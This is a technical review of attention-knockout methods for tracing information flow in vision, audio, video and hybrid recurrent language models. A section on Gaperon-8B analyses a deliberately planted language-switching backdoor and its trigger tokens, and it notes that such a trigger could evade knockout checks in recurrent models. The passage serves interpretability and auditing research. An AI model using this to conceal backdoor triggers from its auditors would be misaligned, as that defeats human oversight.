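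The two routes also seem to carry different information. Kaduri and colleagues kept the internal states of the words "describe the image" and reused them to answer new yes/no questions about the same picture. The model got 61 per cent right with those states alone, 62 per cent with only the most-attended 2 per cent of the image tokens, and 77 per cent with both. Guessing would get 50 per cent, and the normal model got 85 per cent.

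### Which route does the model normally use?

These studies differ in their models, their questions and the attention they block, all at once. Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, compared several tasks and models under the same procedure, using activation patching as well as knockout. For the patching, they ran a model on one image and replaced the states of the question tokens, in every layer, with states from a run on a different image with the same question. If the answer follows the second image, the model is relying on image information carried by the question tokens.

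In Qwen3-VL-4B, the route depended on the task. When the model had to name an object, its answer followed the question tokens in 0 per cent of cases with simple drawn shapes and 3 per cent with photographs. When it had to say where one object was in relation to another, the figures were 98 and 91 per cent. When it had to say where a single object was in the image, it used the direct route for drawn shapes (0 per cent) and mostly the route through the question tokens for photographs (90 per cent).

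Listing the possible answers in the prompt shifted object naming towards the mediated route, but paraphrasing the question did not change the preferred route.

This explains a good part of the dispute. Neo and colleagues asked open questions about what an object was, the kind of question for which Salazar and colleagues found direct reading. Of the six question types Zhang, Yadav and colleagues used, three offer the answers in the question ("wood or metal?") and two involve comparing or combining two objects. Only the sixth type showed a direct effect, and it was slight. The fit isn't perfect, because their example of that type asks for a location in a photograph, which should mostly be mediated.

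Knockout alone would have missed this pattern. Salazar and colleagues also blocked each route in all layers, and blocking the direct route did not reduce Qwen3-VL-4B's accuracy at naming objects, even though patching had shown that the answer followed the image tokens. They argue that the model falls back on the question tokens when it cannot read the image directly. To support this, they gave the model random noise as an image, together with question-token states from a run on the real image. It named the object correctly for 82 per cent of photographs and for every drawn shape.

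However, their scoring makes small effects hard to see, because they counted an answer to an open question as right if it ranked highest among a fixed list of valid answers.

Chat models surround the question with formatting tokens that mark whose turn it is, and Salazar and colleagues left these unblocked. They suggest that visual information may have passed through these tokens when the final position could not attend to the question. Information could also have bypassed their block on the direct route from the image to the final position, since a formatting token after the question can attend to the image and the final position can then attend to that token. Osaka and colleagues blocked the formatting tokens before the answer from attending to the image in Qwen2.5-VL-32B and saw no loss on counting questions. But the question tokens could still attend to the image in that test, so the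 formatting tokens may still serve as a backup.

### The model matters as well

The table gives changes in accuracy, in percentage points, from Salazar and colleagues' all-layer cuts. The photographs come from COCO, a standard image collection.

| Model and task | Final position cut off from image | Question cut off from image | Final position cut off from question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B, naming a drawn shape | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
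| InternVL3.5-4B, naming a drawn shape | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, naming a drawn shape | −0.5 | −75.5 | −16.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B, relations in photographs | +1.6 | −27.5 | +0.7 |
| InternVL3.5-4B, relations in photographs | −0.7 | −23.4 | −3.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, relations in photographs | −0.9 | −26.1 | −22.7 |

Blocking LLaVA's question tokens from attending to the image reduced its accuracy at naming shapes from 100 to 24.5 per cent, the same as its score with no image. The same block had no effect on the other two models. Much of the early work used LLaVA, so its strong reliance on the route through the question tokens may have made this route look more universal than it is.

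Salazar and colleagues reused Neo and colleagues' questions with Qwen3-VL-4B. When they blocked the final position from attending to any of the image, accuracy rose by 1.4 points. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, blocking only the object and its surroundings had reduced performance by a third. The stricter scoring in the LLaVA experiment could explain some of the difference, but probably not all of it.

The LLaVA result is also hard to reconcile with patching, which suggested that LLaVA, too, reads the shape directly from the image when naming it. If the question tokens don't normally carry the shape, it is odd that blocking them from reading the image eliminates the answer.

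One explanation is that question tokens computed without the image pass misleading information to the rest of the model. Kaduri and colleagues found something similar when they blocked "describe the image" from reading the image. The score fell to 0, even though the generated words could still read every image token. The output was an apology for being unable to describe images. The block may have removed the information that there was an image to describe, rather than the contents of the image.

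A large drop after blocking attention between the question and the image is weaker evidence than it looks that visual information reaches the answer through the question. Shi and colleagues have the clearest case, in the robot model π0.5. On a set of long tasks, the model succeeded 93.5 per cent of the time. Blocking attention between image and instruction while the model processed the prompt reduced this to 0. When they also blocked attention from the actions to the instruction, success recovered to 71.5 per cent. The visual information had evidently been available to the actions without passing through the instruction, and the altered instruction states were interfering. Success did not recover on their other three sets of tasks, so this explanation can't be complete.

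Robot models also differ on the same tasks. The other model that Shi and colleagues studied in detail was OpenVLA. Unlike π0.5, it kept some of its ability on most tasks when its actions could not read the image. Its success rate on the spatial tasks, for example, fell from 75.5 to 44 per cent. It failed every time when its actions could not read the prompt. Some of that failure must come from losing the instruction, but OpenVLA clearly depends less on reading the image at the moment of acting.

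### Sound and video

Audio models show a similar split between tasks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues compared transcription with multiple-choice questions about sounds in four models, including Qwen3-Omni and Audio-Flamingo-Next. For transcription, blocking the answer from the audio generally did the most damage. For the questions, the indirect route from audio to prompt to answer mattered more. Blocking the prompt from the audio tended to do damage in earlier layers, and blocking the answer from the prompt tended to do so in later ones. One model, Step-Audio-R1, also depended strongly on the prompt when transcribing.

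A plausible reason for the contrast is that a transcript requires every word of the recording, while a multiple-choice answer requires only one fact about it. But the tasks also differ in output length, and the questions list their options, which shifted vision models towards mediation. A test with short open questions about the same recordings would separate these explanations.

Video adds a stage in which frames exchange information, because information about movement is spread across them. In *Map the Flow*, Kim, Kim and Han (2025) fine-tuned an image model, LLaVA-NeXT-7B, on video and fed it eight frames at a time. They blocked each frame from attending to earlier frames in the first half of the layers. On tasks with two answer options, the model got wrong 18 to 24 per cent of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. On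 tasks with four options, it got 45 and 61 per cent wrong, compared with 75 per cent from guessing. Some answers reversed the movement, such as describing a person standing up as sitting down.

In a similar test with sliding windows, cutting attention between frames had little effect on the original image model, which suggests that the model learned to connect frames during video training. The information then took the mediated route, from video to question in the early and middle layers and from question to final position in later ones. As a check, Kim and colleagues blocked all attention except along the routes they had identified. This removed 58 per cent of the attention edges in their main model and left its performance about the same.

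### When the answer is more than one word

Most of these experiments test a single predicted token or treat the whole answer as one block. Osaka and colleagues instead blocked attention to the image separately while Qwen2.5-VL-32B processed a question and while it wrote the answer. On counting tasks, the model needed the image only while processing the question when it gave a short answer. When it reasoned step by step, it also needed the image while writing.

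The instruction to reason does not explain this, because a model that received the instruction but had to answer at once showed no loss. The effect seems to depend on whether the necessary facts are already in the text. In one task, the model had to count objects of a given colour in part of a picture. Blocking the image before the model had written down the colours hurt its accuracy, but blocking it afterwards made no observed difference. Before that point, replacing the stored image states with those of a recoloured picture also moved the model's answers towards the count in the new picture. This is better evidence than knockout alone, because disruption by itself would not favour a particular wrong number.

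Whether cached states are kept or recomputed cannot explain the disagreement over single-token answers, because in a left-to-right model, blocking attention from the final position doesn't change anything computed at earlier positions. The choice can matter in a longer answer if the states of the words already written hold visual information that isn't in the text.

Osaka and colleagues tested this by giving the model the same 64 tokens of reasoning twice and recomputing its hidden states each time. Blocking attention to the image for the rest of the answer lowered accuracy from 87 to 81 per cent when the question tokens could attend to the image, and from 80 to 66 per cent when they could not. Because the visible text was identical, the difference must come from information already in the hidden states.

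### Testing only the questions a model gets right

Zhang, Yadav and colleagues dropped most of the question groups on which the models did poorly, then kept only the questions answered correctly. Kim and colleagues also used only correctly answered questions, and Zhang, Zhou and colleagues mostly did. Salazar and colleagues filtered the questions for their patching experiments but measured accuracy over all questions in their knockout experiments.

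The difference is easy to write down. Suppose a model gets a share $a$ of questions right, and a cut breaks a share $b$ of the right answers and repairs a share $w$ of the wrong ones. Accuracy over all questions changes by

$$\Delta = (1-a)w - ab$$

Among correctly answered questions, the change is $-b$, which can never be positive. Any cut that disturbs the model at random therefore looks harmful, and a cut that helps overall looks harmless at best.

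Testing only questions that the model already answers correctly would miss cases where blocking the direct route helps. InternVL3.5-4B got only 27.6 per cent of one set of location questions right, and blocking attention from its final position to the image raised its accuracy by 13.6 percentage points. Blocking must therefore have corrected at least 19 per cent of the wrong answers. Salazar and colleagues suggest that reading the image directly sometimes adds a noisy, competing signal.

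There is a good reason to filter, though. LLaVA-1.5-7B got 28.5 per cent right on relations between drawn shapes, against 24.8 per cent with no image. None of the three cuts lowered its accuracy by more than 3.7 points, but the image had added only 3.7 points, so the result doesn't show which routes the model uses.

The early studies on both sides of the disagreement about the direct route chose questions their models could handle, so the filter does not explain why they disagreed. It does limit what they can show about failures. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues began with a failure. Joining two recordings end to end barely affected transcription, but reduced Audio-Flamingo-Next's accuracy on environmental sounds from 98 per cent for single clips to 54 per cent for questions about the pair. Simple classifiers could still recover the sounds from the prompt's internal states with up to 82 per cent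 accuracy, so the information was still present. The knockouts could not show where the model went wrong in using it, because they used standard recordings that the models already handled well.

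## What does a knockout miss when information has already moved?

Suppose a prompt has three tokens: A, B and a last one, where the model predicts the answer. At layer 3, B attends to A and copies its content into B's residual stream. At layer 10, the last position attends to B. To test whether A matters, an experimenter blocks attention from the last position to A at layer 10. The prediction doesn't change, even though it uses content from A, because the last position can still get that content from B.

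| Reading the experimenter blocks | Does A's content still reach the last position? |
|---|---|
| last position from A, layer 10 | yes |
| last position from A, every layer | yes |
| B from A, layer 10 | yes |
| B from A, layer 3 | no |
| last position from B, layer 10 | no |

The bottom row can mislead too. Someone who saw only that result might think the content came from B.

Information that travels through another token in this way is relayed. Information can also leak without B. If the last position reads A directly at layer 8, that content stays in its residual stream, and blocking the same edge at layer 10 is too late. A window covering layers 6 to 10 would block this early copying, but no window on that edge, however wide, can block a relay, because the relay never uses the edge. The experimenter also has to block other positions, including B, from reading A.

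Geva and colleagues list early copying among the limitations of their method and give two replies. First, they block a range of layers, which makes such leakage less likely. Second, they were looking for critical edges, which are still critical even if some information leaked past the block. The second reply is sound for large effects, since leakage usually hides a dependence rather than creating one. It doesn't cover small effects, and the dispute over image routes was partly about those.

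### Wider windows

Suharitdamrong, Awais and colleagues (2026), in *From Senses to Decisions*, tested how much window width matters. They gave Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, a 36-layer model that takes video with sound, multiple-choice questions such as "Who speaks right before the notebook is opened?" They blocked attention from the question to the video, from the question to the audio, and from the last position to the question, in windows of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11 layers.

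Windows of one and three layers gave shallow, noisy drops in probability, which the paper attributes to information bypassing the block through the remaining edges. With 11 layers, the drop from blocking the question spread over so much of the network that the recovery, which marks the end of the transfer, was no longer visible. Windows of seven and nine layers both gave clear dips. The paper uses seven because nine tended to blur the recovery and would cover almost a third of the 28 layers in the 7B version of the model.

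Blocking a window of $k$ layers blurs the location of a reading. Suppose the model reads an edge in $m$ consecutive layers and needs every reading. The window then does damage wherever it overlaps any of those layers, at $m + k - 1$ positions, so a reading confined to one layer produces a dip 11 positions wide when $k$ is 11. If any one of the $m$ readings is enough, the window does damage only where it covers all of them, at $k - m + 1$ positions, and a window narrower than $m$ has no effect. So a dip that appears only once the window reaches a certain width suggests that several layers can supply the same information. Geva and colleagues give a looser version of this explanation for their null result with single-layer blocks in GPT-2, suggesting that several layers may process the relation.

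Choosing the window width that gives the cleanest dip is a little circular, because a clean dip doesn't show that the window blocked every bypass. Wide windows also disrupt small networks more. Endy and colleagues found that knockout impaired their smallest models much more than larger ones, possibly because a nine-layer window covered 37.5 per cent of the smallest models' layers.

Researchers can limit this problem by blocking attention both in windows of layers and across all layers, and by testing each step of a possible indirect route separately. *Deneb-Vritra* does both, using four-layer windows that shift two layers at a time. Each option in its prompts has a marker, a name and a description. It separately blocks the marker's attention to the description, the marker's attention to the name, and the name's attention to the description. If information from the description reaches the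 marker through the name, the first block alone would miss it.

Information can pass through several positions before it reaches the last one. When Suharitdamrong and colleagues blocked the last position from attending to both video and audio, the answer's probability hardly changed. Blocking the question from attending to both in the middle layers caused large drops. They then divided the question into the letter of the correct option, the letters of the wrong options and the remaining text. Video and audio information reached the correct letter, partly through the remaining text, and then moved from that letter to the last position in late layers. Blocking the last position from attending to the remaining text therefore had no effect, even though that text had passed on video and audio information in four of five types of task.

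The order of the prompt also changes which positions relay information. In another set of tasks, the model had to match a reference item, such as an audio clip, to one of four candidates, such as images. The reference came after the candidates and the question. Information from both moved to the reference, and from there to the last position. Information from the candidates also moved through the option letters. Blocking attention from the last position to the candidates or the question had a negligible effect, so a researcher who tested only those connections could wrongly conclude that the model ignored both.

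They also tried deleting tokens partway through the network, which closes every route out of them at once. They dropped the video and audio tokens after layer 26 and the question text, apart from the options, after layer 29. Accuracy on questions about what someone said went from 50.25 to 49.75 per cent. Across all 26 types of question in a second data set, WorldSense, it went from 45.75 to 46.23 per cent. This is better evidence that information has already moved than a small drop in accuracy after blocking one edge, because no later token can relay content from a deleted token. It doesn't show when, before those layers, the information moved.

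### Sweeps from either end

A cumulative sweep avoids choosing a fixed width. The experimenter can block layer 0, then layers 0 and 1, and so on upwards, or start at the last layer and work downwards, adding one layer at a time. If the answer survives a block on layers 0 to 12, reading after layer 12 is enough. If it survives a block from layer 13 to the top, reading up to layer 12 is enough. The answer can survive both blocks when the model could read the information either early or late, and neither when it needs to read at both depths.

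In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) swept in both directions. They studied Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model whose developers had planted a harmless backdoor during training. Three Latin words, nine tokens in all, make the model switch from English to French. They measured the average logit of a set of French words minus that of a set of English words.

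When the researchers blocked the trigger tokens from layer 0 upwards, the French signal disappeared with layer 0 alone and did not return as they added layers. When they worked downwards instead, blocking only late layers had no effect, but the signal weakened gradually as they extended the block down to layer 17. They conclude that layers 0 and 17 are the two critical layers.

The evidence for layer 0 is stronger than for layer 17. The upward sweep cannot test layer 17, because every block that reached it also included layer 0, which had already removed the signal. The case for layer 17 rests on the downward sweep, where the gradual decline suggests that several layers contribute. That result is hard to reconcile with Kulumba and colleagues' activation patching, which indicated that the trigger's information reached the final position in layers 3 to 7. If all of it had arrived by then, blocking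 from layer 8 upwards should have no effect. Patching did give the attention sublayer at layer 17 an average effect of 22 per cent, but the effect varied widely between prompts, and zeroing the sublayer's output did not reduce the switch enough to establish layer 17's role, which they leave open.

Their block also differs from standard knockout because it sets the cached keys and values of the trigger tokens to zero. A zero key gives an attention score of 0, not minus infinity. In the earlier example with scores of 2, 1 and 0, zeroing the first key changes the weights to about 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. The first position contributes nothing, since its value is zero, but it still takes about a fifth of the weight. The reading position therefore gets less from the remaining tokens than it would under a mask, which may account for some of the effect.

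In the same model, the information from the first eight trigger tokens had moved elsewhere by layer 28. From that layer onwards, corrupting all eight together made almost no difference, while corrupting the ninth, which is also the final position, removed the switch to French. A late knockout of the first eight would suggest that they don't matter, even though the model switched to French because of them.

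### An X-ray and its written report

The most detailed example varies both the layers and the set of reading positions. In *Modalens*, Cajas Ordóñez, Lange and colleagues (2026) gave MedGemma-27B, a 62-layer medical model, chest X-rays, the radiologist's report on each, and yes-or-no questions about what the X-ray shows. They ran every case twice, once with the original X-ray and once with an X-ray from another study, usually of the same patient, while keeping the report and question the same. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the swap changed the answer.

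Swapping the image changed 1.50 per cent of answers in a sample of 400 cases when the report was in the prompt, and 12.00 per cent when it was not. The model evidently relies on the report when it has one, so a block that really hides the report should raise this flip rate. A higher flip rate means that the answer depends more on which image the model received, not that the answer is more or less accurate.

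| What cannot read the report | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| nothing blocked | 1.50% |
| blocked in a single layer | at most 2.50% |
| only the answer position | at most 2.00% |
| all other text, from layer 0 upwards | 7.75% |
| all other text, from layer 20 upwards | 12.25% |
| all other text, from layer 22 upwards | 14.00% |
| all other text, from layer 28 upwards | 2.00% |
| report left out of the prompt | 12.00% |

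The cumulative results show that at least some layers matter, even though blocking any single layer tested changes few answers. If the question can pick up the report's content in any of twenty layers, blocking one leaves nineteen. The flip rate, like accuracy, misses any effect too small to change the answer. Separately, later components may compensate for the blocked attention. Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues ran the knockout at only 21 of the 62 layers, so the maximum flip rate of 2.50 per cent, or ten flips against the usual six, comes from about a third of the network.

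Blocking attention to the report from the answer position alone changes little, as we would expect if later tokens relay the report's content. Those tokens can attend to the report, and the answer position can then attend to them. Blocking their attention to the report as well closes that route.

The effect also depends on the layer where the block starts. A block that starts at layer 28 does almost nothing, presumably because other tokens already hold what the model needs from the report. The paper puts the boundary near layer 24 but limits its claim about the report to blocks starting at layers 0 to 20. Between layers 22 and 27, blocking the question and the instruction also raised the flip rate, so a flip there might only mean that the model no longer had the information about what it had to answer. The 14.00 per cent flip rate at layer 22 is higher than the rate with no report at all,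 and the paper attributes the excess to disruption.

The 7.75 per cent is harder to explain. A block from layer 0 includes every edge that a block from layer 20 does, and more, yet it produces fewer flips. They say the answer position can still read the report directly, and the report's tokens still shift the positions of everything after them. The first reason is hard to reconcile with their description of the block, which covers all text outside the report and so should include the answer position. Either that position could read the report and the block was incomplete, or it couldn't and the report's content had no attention route left.

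Another of their experiments supports the second reading. On the full set of 3,199 cases, they replaced the report with neutral prose of the same length and got a flip rate of 8.2 per cent. Clinical boilerplate gave 7.1 per cent, and leaving out the report gave 10.3 per cent. So 7.75 per cent is close to the rate expected from a report with no useful content, and the comparison with a missing report may make the block seem to let through more information than it does. The samples differ, though, and this explanation doesn't account for why blocks that start later produce more flips.

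A broad block may also change the output almost regardless of which tokens it hides. On 52 medical questions without reports, hiding every image token from the text changed 48.1 per cent of answers, while hiding the same number of random tokens changed 51.9 per cent. The result therefore can't show that the image itself mattered.

### Recurrent layers

In models such as Qwen3.5, which mix attention with recurrent layers that carry a running state, information can still move between tokens through the recurrent layers, however wide the attention mask. These layers can make up most of the network. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) covers two small hybrid models. One has 24 layers, 18 with linear attention (a recurrent design) and only 6 with ordinary attention. The other has 36 blocks, each with an attention path and a recurrent path side by side.

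With $s_t$ for the state after token $t$, $u_t$ for the input and $y_t$ for the output, a common form of recurrent layer is

$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t u_t, \qquad y_t = C_t s_t$$

where $A_t$ controls how much of the old state survives. Substituting each state into the next gives

$$y_r = \sum_{c \le r} C_r \left(\prod_{t=c+1}^{r} A_t\right) B_c\, u_c$$

The factor in front of $u_c$ acts like an attention weight from position $r$ to position $c$. Endy and colleagues set these factors to zero in Mamba.

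Even within a single layer, that cut can let information through. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) points out that Mamba uses a short convolution to blend each token with the three before it, before updating the state. The inputs for the next three tokens therefore also contain information about that token. In "Beats Music is owned by", if each word is one token, the final token, "by", is the third after "Music". Setting the entry between "by" and "Music" to zero leaves the convolution in place, so the final position can still receive information about "Music". Endy and colleagues reply that their simple cut reproduces the patterns found in transformers. This shows that the cut removes something important, but the true dependence could still be larger than the measured drop.

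In a model that combines attention with recurrent layers, how much an attention mask misses depends on the kind of information. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, had Qwen3.5 and Falcon-H1 process a prompt, then discarded either the attention cache or the recurrent state. With only the attention cache, the models kept 64 to 98 per cent of their accuracy at retrieving exact items from the prompt. With only the recurrent state, they retrieved nothing correctly. However, they answered in the right language 70 to 80 per cent of the time with only the recurrent state, compared with 1 per cent with only the attention cache. When the cache and the state came from different prompts, the answer took its content from the prompt that supplied the cache and its language from the prompt that supplied the state.

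Attention knockout should therefore work reasonably well for finding where a model that mixes attention and recurrent layers gets a name or a number, but it would probably miss an instruction about which language to use. A trigger like the one in Gaperon could also look harmless under knockout if the model carried it in its recurrent state.

Retrieval also relies on the recurrent layers, which determine what attention looks for. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) tested this by copying the recurrent states of three layers from one prompt into another just before the last token. In 99 per cent of cases, the model then looked up the entry requested in the first prompt. Copying the states of either of two other groups of layers had no effect. *The Key Handoff* (2026) likewise finds that recurrent layers supply the key for the lookup. In the model Granite-H, a single recurrent layer supplies most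 of the key, while in Nemotron-H several layers contribute.

In a model that has both attention and a recurrent state, blocking the final position from attending to the question might change nothing, because the recurrent state has already carried the question's information there. The experimenter would have to block both routes. Discarding the whole recurrent state blocks the second, but it also removes what the state carried from every other earlier token, so the experimenter can no longer tell which token mattered.

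## Where does the blocked attention go?

When a knockout blocks some positions, softmax redistributes their attention weight among the rest. The head's output therefore loses what the blocked positions contributed and gets more from every other position, and the knockout measures the combined effect of both changes.

The arithmetic for a single head is short. Let $\alpha_j$ be the weight on position $j$ and $v_j$ its value vector, so that the head's output is $o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$. For a set $B$ of blocked positions, let $m$ be the attention mass they held and $v$ the weighted mean of their values:

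$$m = \sum_{j \in B} \alpha_j, \qquad v = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \in B} \alpha_j v_j$$

Masking removes the blocked terms from the softmax denominator and leaves the other terms alone. Every remaining weight therefore grows by a factor of $1/(1-m)$, and the remaining positions keep their proportions to one another. The new output is $(o - mv)/(1-m)$, and subtracting the old one gives the change:

$$\Delta_{\text{mask}} = \frac{m\,(o - v)}{1-m}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{zero}} = -mv$$

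The second expression is for value zeroing, which leaves the weights as they were.

If $u$ is the weighted mean value of the positions that remain, then $o = mv + (1-m)u$, and masking changes the output by $m(u - v)$. Masking replaces the average value of the blocked positions with the average value of the rest, while value zeroing replaces it with zero. Masking therefore has little effect on the head when the blocked positions received little attention, or when their average value was close to that of the rest, no matter how much of the output they supplied.

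When $m$ is 0.99, the factor $1/(1-m)$ makes the remaining weights a hundred times larger. The change in the head's output still can't exceed the difference between $u$ and $v$, but the new output comes entirely from positions that the head had almost ignored. This explains why the extraction rate fell to zero when Geva and colleagues let the final position attend only to the first token. Every head in the window had to output that token's value vector, regardless of its query.

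Mudarisov, Burtsev and State (2026) derive equivalent formulas in *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*. They also point out that adding the same vector to every value leaves the effect of masking unchanged but changes the effect of removing a contribution without rescaling. Value zeroing is therefore sensitive to any component that all the tokens' values share, even though that component doesn't help identify which token the head read.

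They also measured how much the choice matters. On passages of 1,024 tokens, they kept only the most attended tokens at every head, layer and reading position, and found the smallest number that kept the model's prediction loss within 5 per cent of normal. When they left the kept weights unchanged, which has the same immediate effect as zeroing the other tokens' values, Gemma-7B needed 226 tokens. When they rescaled the kept weights to sum to one, it needed 7. The numbers were 33 and 15 for Qwen-2.5-7B, and 14 and 8 for Mistral-7B. The two sets of runs may not have used identical passages, but that could hardly explain the thirtyfold gap for Gemma-7B.

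Rescaling doesn't always make a cut milder. When Mudarisov and colleagues ranked tokens by the size of their contribution and allowed a 10 per cent loss, Mistral-7B needed 9 tokens without rescaling and 11 with it. This is possible because rescaling does more damage to the output whenever $u - v$ is a longer vector than $v$.

### Three small cases

The table shows both interventions applied to heads whose values are single numbers. In the first case, two tokens carry the same content. In the second, the head attends mostly to an attention sink with a value of about zero. In the third, the first token supports the right answer and the second supports a wrong one, so the output measures how strongly the head pushes towards the right answer.

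| Weights and values | Token cut | Intact output | After masking | After value zeroing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1; values 1, 1, 0 | first | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.3 |
| | second | 0.9 | 0.86 | 0.6 |
| | first and second | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.1; values 0, 1 | first (the sink) | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| | second | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5, 0.4, 0.1; values 1, −1, 0 | first | 0.1 | −0.8 | −0.4 |

In the first case, the first token supplies two thirds of the output, yet masking it lowers the output by only a sixth, because most of the freed weight goes to the second token, which has the same value. Masking the second token alone lowers the output even less. The two separate drops add up to about 0.19, while masking both tokens lowers the output by the full 0.9. Under value zeroing, the separate drops are 0.6 and 0.3, which add up to 0.9. Within one head, the drops from value zeroing always add up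 this way, because zeroing a token's value removes its contribution without changing the others.

In the sink case, masking has the opposite error and overstates the blocked token's contribution. The token contributes nothing, so value zeroing correctly leaves the output unchanged, but masking makes the output ten times larger. That change is nine times as large as the one from masking the only token with any content, so ranking the two tokens by knockout effect would put them in the wrong order. This may be why Geva and colleagues' drops shrank so much when they left the first token readable.

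In the third case, masking turns a slight preference for the right answer into a strong preference for the wrong one. Losing the right token lowers the output by 0.5, and the extra weight on its competitor lowers it by another 0.4. In a knockout curve, both drops would count as evidence that the model needed the first token. That conclusion would be correct, but the size of the effect would depend on which other tokens were attracting attention. If the 0.4 weight were on a neutral token instead of the competitor, masking the first token would lower the output from 0.5 to 0.

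Running both interventions on the same edges helps to separate these cases. A large effect from zeroing and a small one from masking suggest that the remaining tokens carry similar content. The reverse pattern suggests that masking had its effect by amplifying other tokens. Neither pattern is proof, because both inferences are about one head's output, which the rest of the network processes further before producing the answer.

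### When the remaining tokens carry the same content

*GIM* (Edin, Csordás and colleagues, 2025) calls the first of these patterns attention self-repair. Self-repair usually means that later components compensate for a missing one, but here the compensation happens within a single softmax. It requires that several positions receive substantial weight and that their values affect the output in similar ways. In the paper's example, the weights are 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and the values are 1, 1 and 0, so blocking either of the first two positions doesn't change the output.

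Switching from knockouts to gradients doesn't avoid the problem. A gradient measures how fast the output would change if some internal quantity changed very slightly, and researchers often use it as a cheap substitute for many reruns. Write $a_j$ for the attention score of position $j$ before the softmax, $z$ for the model's output logit, and $g_j$ for the gradient of $z$ with respect to the weight $\alpha_j$. Then

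$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial a_j} = \alpha_j\left(g_j - \sum_k \alpha_k g_k\right)$$

The bracket is the difference between what position $j$ supplies and the average of what the head already receives. If all the positions with substantial weight supply about the same thing, each is close to the average and its gradient is close to zero, because raising one token's score slightly would only take weight from others that supply the same thing. In the case with weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the gradient for the first token is $0.6 \times (1 - 0.9) = 0.06$, although that token contributes 0.6 to the output.

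To see whether this happens in real models, Edin and colleagues chose attention rows where several positions contributed significantly to the output. In each row they ablated the two largest scores, first separately and then together. The joint effect was consistently larger than the sum of the separate effects, most clearly in the top 5 per cent of cases. They illustrate this with a small Llama model that judges whether claims are true, and report similar results for other models and data sets.

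Some of that excess follows from the arithmetic. If two tokens both raise the output above the head's average, masking them together must lower the output by more than the two separate masks combined, because the joint change has a smaller denominator. The size of the excess is more interesting, but the measure has limits. Edin and colleagues held the gradients fixed and computed the change in $\sum_k \alpha_k g_k$ instead of running the rest of the network after each ablation, deliberately keeping compensation by other components out of the result. This isolates the effect of the softmax well, but it doesn't show how often a model's answer would survive one mask and fail after two. They also chose rows with more than one contributing position, which are the rows where self-repair can occur.

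Edin and colleagues argue that a token can deserve credit even if removing it changes nothing, drawing on a case from Judea Pearl. Two soldiers fire at a prisoner, and either shot alone would kill him. Removing one bullet would not save him, but both soldiers are responsible. By the same reasoning, both tokens in the example deserve credit because both were contributing before anyone intervened. A token that starts to contribute only after the cut deserves none. This is a sensible rule for deciding what the intact model uses, but a knockout is not enough to apply it, because it measures only the difference between the outcomes with and without the cut.

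Their remedy changes the gradient but leaves the forward pass, and so the model's predictions, as they are. When the method computes gradients, it recalculates the attention weights with a higher softmax temperature, which makes them more even. With a temperature of 2, the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. The third token, whose value differs, now counts for more, so the gap between the first token's value and the average grows from 0.1 to 0.19. The terms that nearly cancelled now cancel less.

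The full method, GIM, combines this temperature step with two other changes to the gradient computation. Edin and colleagues tested it by removing the tokens it ranked highest and lowest and measuring how much the output changed. It did better than five other gradient methods in most combinations of seven models and six data sets. The temperature step helped in most models but sometimes hurt in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, for reasons they could not establish. They also acknowledge that a higher temperature alters gradients in several ways, so the improvement may not come from correcting self-repair. The step doesn't help if nearly every position in the row has similar content, because evening out the weights then barely changes the content that is mixed together.

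### Estimating a knockout without running it

LLaVA-1.5-7B has 1,024 heads, so blocking each one separately takes 1,024 altered runs for a single word of a caption. *WISH* (Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues, 2026) instead uses gradients to estimate the effect of blocking each head. To show which parts of an image led a vision-language model to produce a given word, the method first finds the heads whose attention to the image mattered for that word.

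They measure the effect at the layer where the head sits, by applying the model's final vocabulary projection to the residual stream there. The estimated drop in the word's logit when one head can no longer read a set $B$ of image tokens is

$$\Delta(B) \approx \frac{\sum_{j \in B} \alpha_j\,(g_j - \bar g)}{1 - m}, \qquad \bar g = \sum_k \alpha_k g_k$$

where $g_j$ is now the gradient of that layer's logit. A positive result means that blocking would lower the logit.

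Each term in the numerator has the same form as the gradient that vanishes under self-repair. Subtracting $\bar g$ accounts for the freed weight moving to other tokens, and dividing by $1 - m$ accounts for how much weight moves. The estimate is exact for the head's own output because it uses the true weights before and after the mask. It approximates only the step from that output to the logit, which it treats as linear.

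The formula therefore reproduces a knockout's results, including its underestimates. For the weights 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, it gives a drop of $0.06/0.4 = 0.15$ for blocking the first token, exactly the underestimate in the table. For blocking the first two together, it gives $0.09/0.1 = 0.9$, which is also exact. The same backward pass works for both calculations, so an experimenter could screen many sets of tokens and run real knockouts only on the promising ones.

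Wahba and colleagues use a variant of the estimate that includes only the image tokens whose individual term is positive, so it ranks heads by their evidence for a word and ignores any evidence against it. For the word "sheep" in one caption by LLaVA-1.5, they kept 71 of the 1,024 heads. They then ran actual knockouts in six models and found that the selected heads affected the predicted words more than heads chosen by five other criteria, which supports the ranking. However, the estimate stops at the head's own layer, so it leaves out how later layers respond.

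### High attention, little content

Renormalisation has the most weight to redistribute when the blocked token is an attention sink. Softmax makes a head attend to something even when no token is useful to it, and the head can attend to a token with a very small value vector with little effect on its output. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (Zheng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in several language models in which the first token received over 30 per cent of attention on average in more than 90 per cent of heads.

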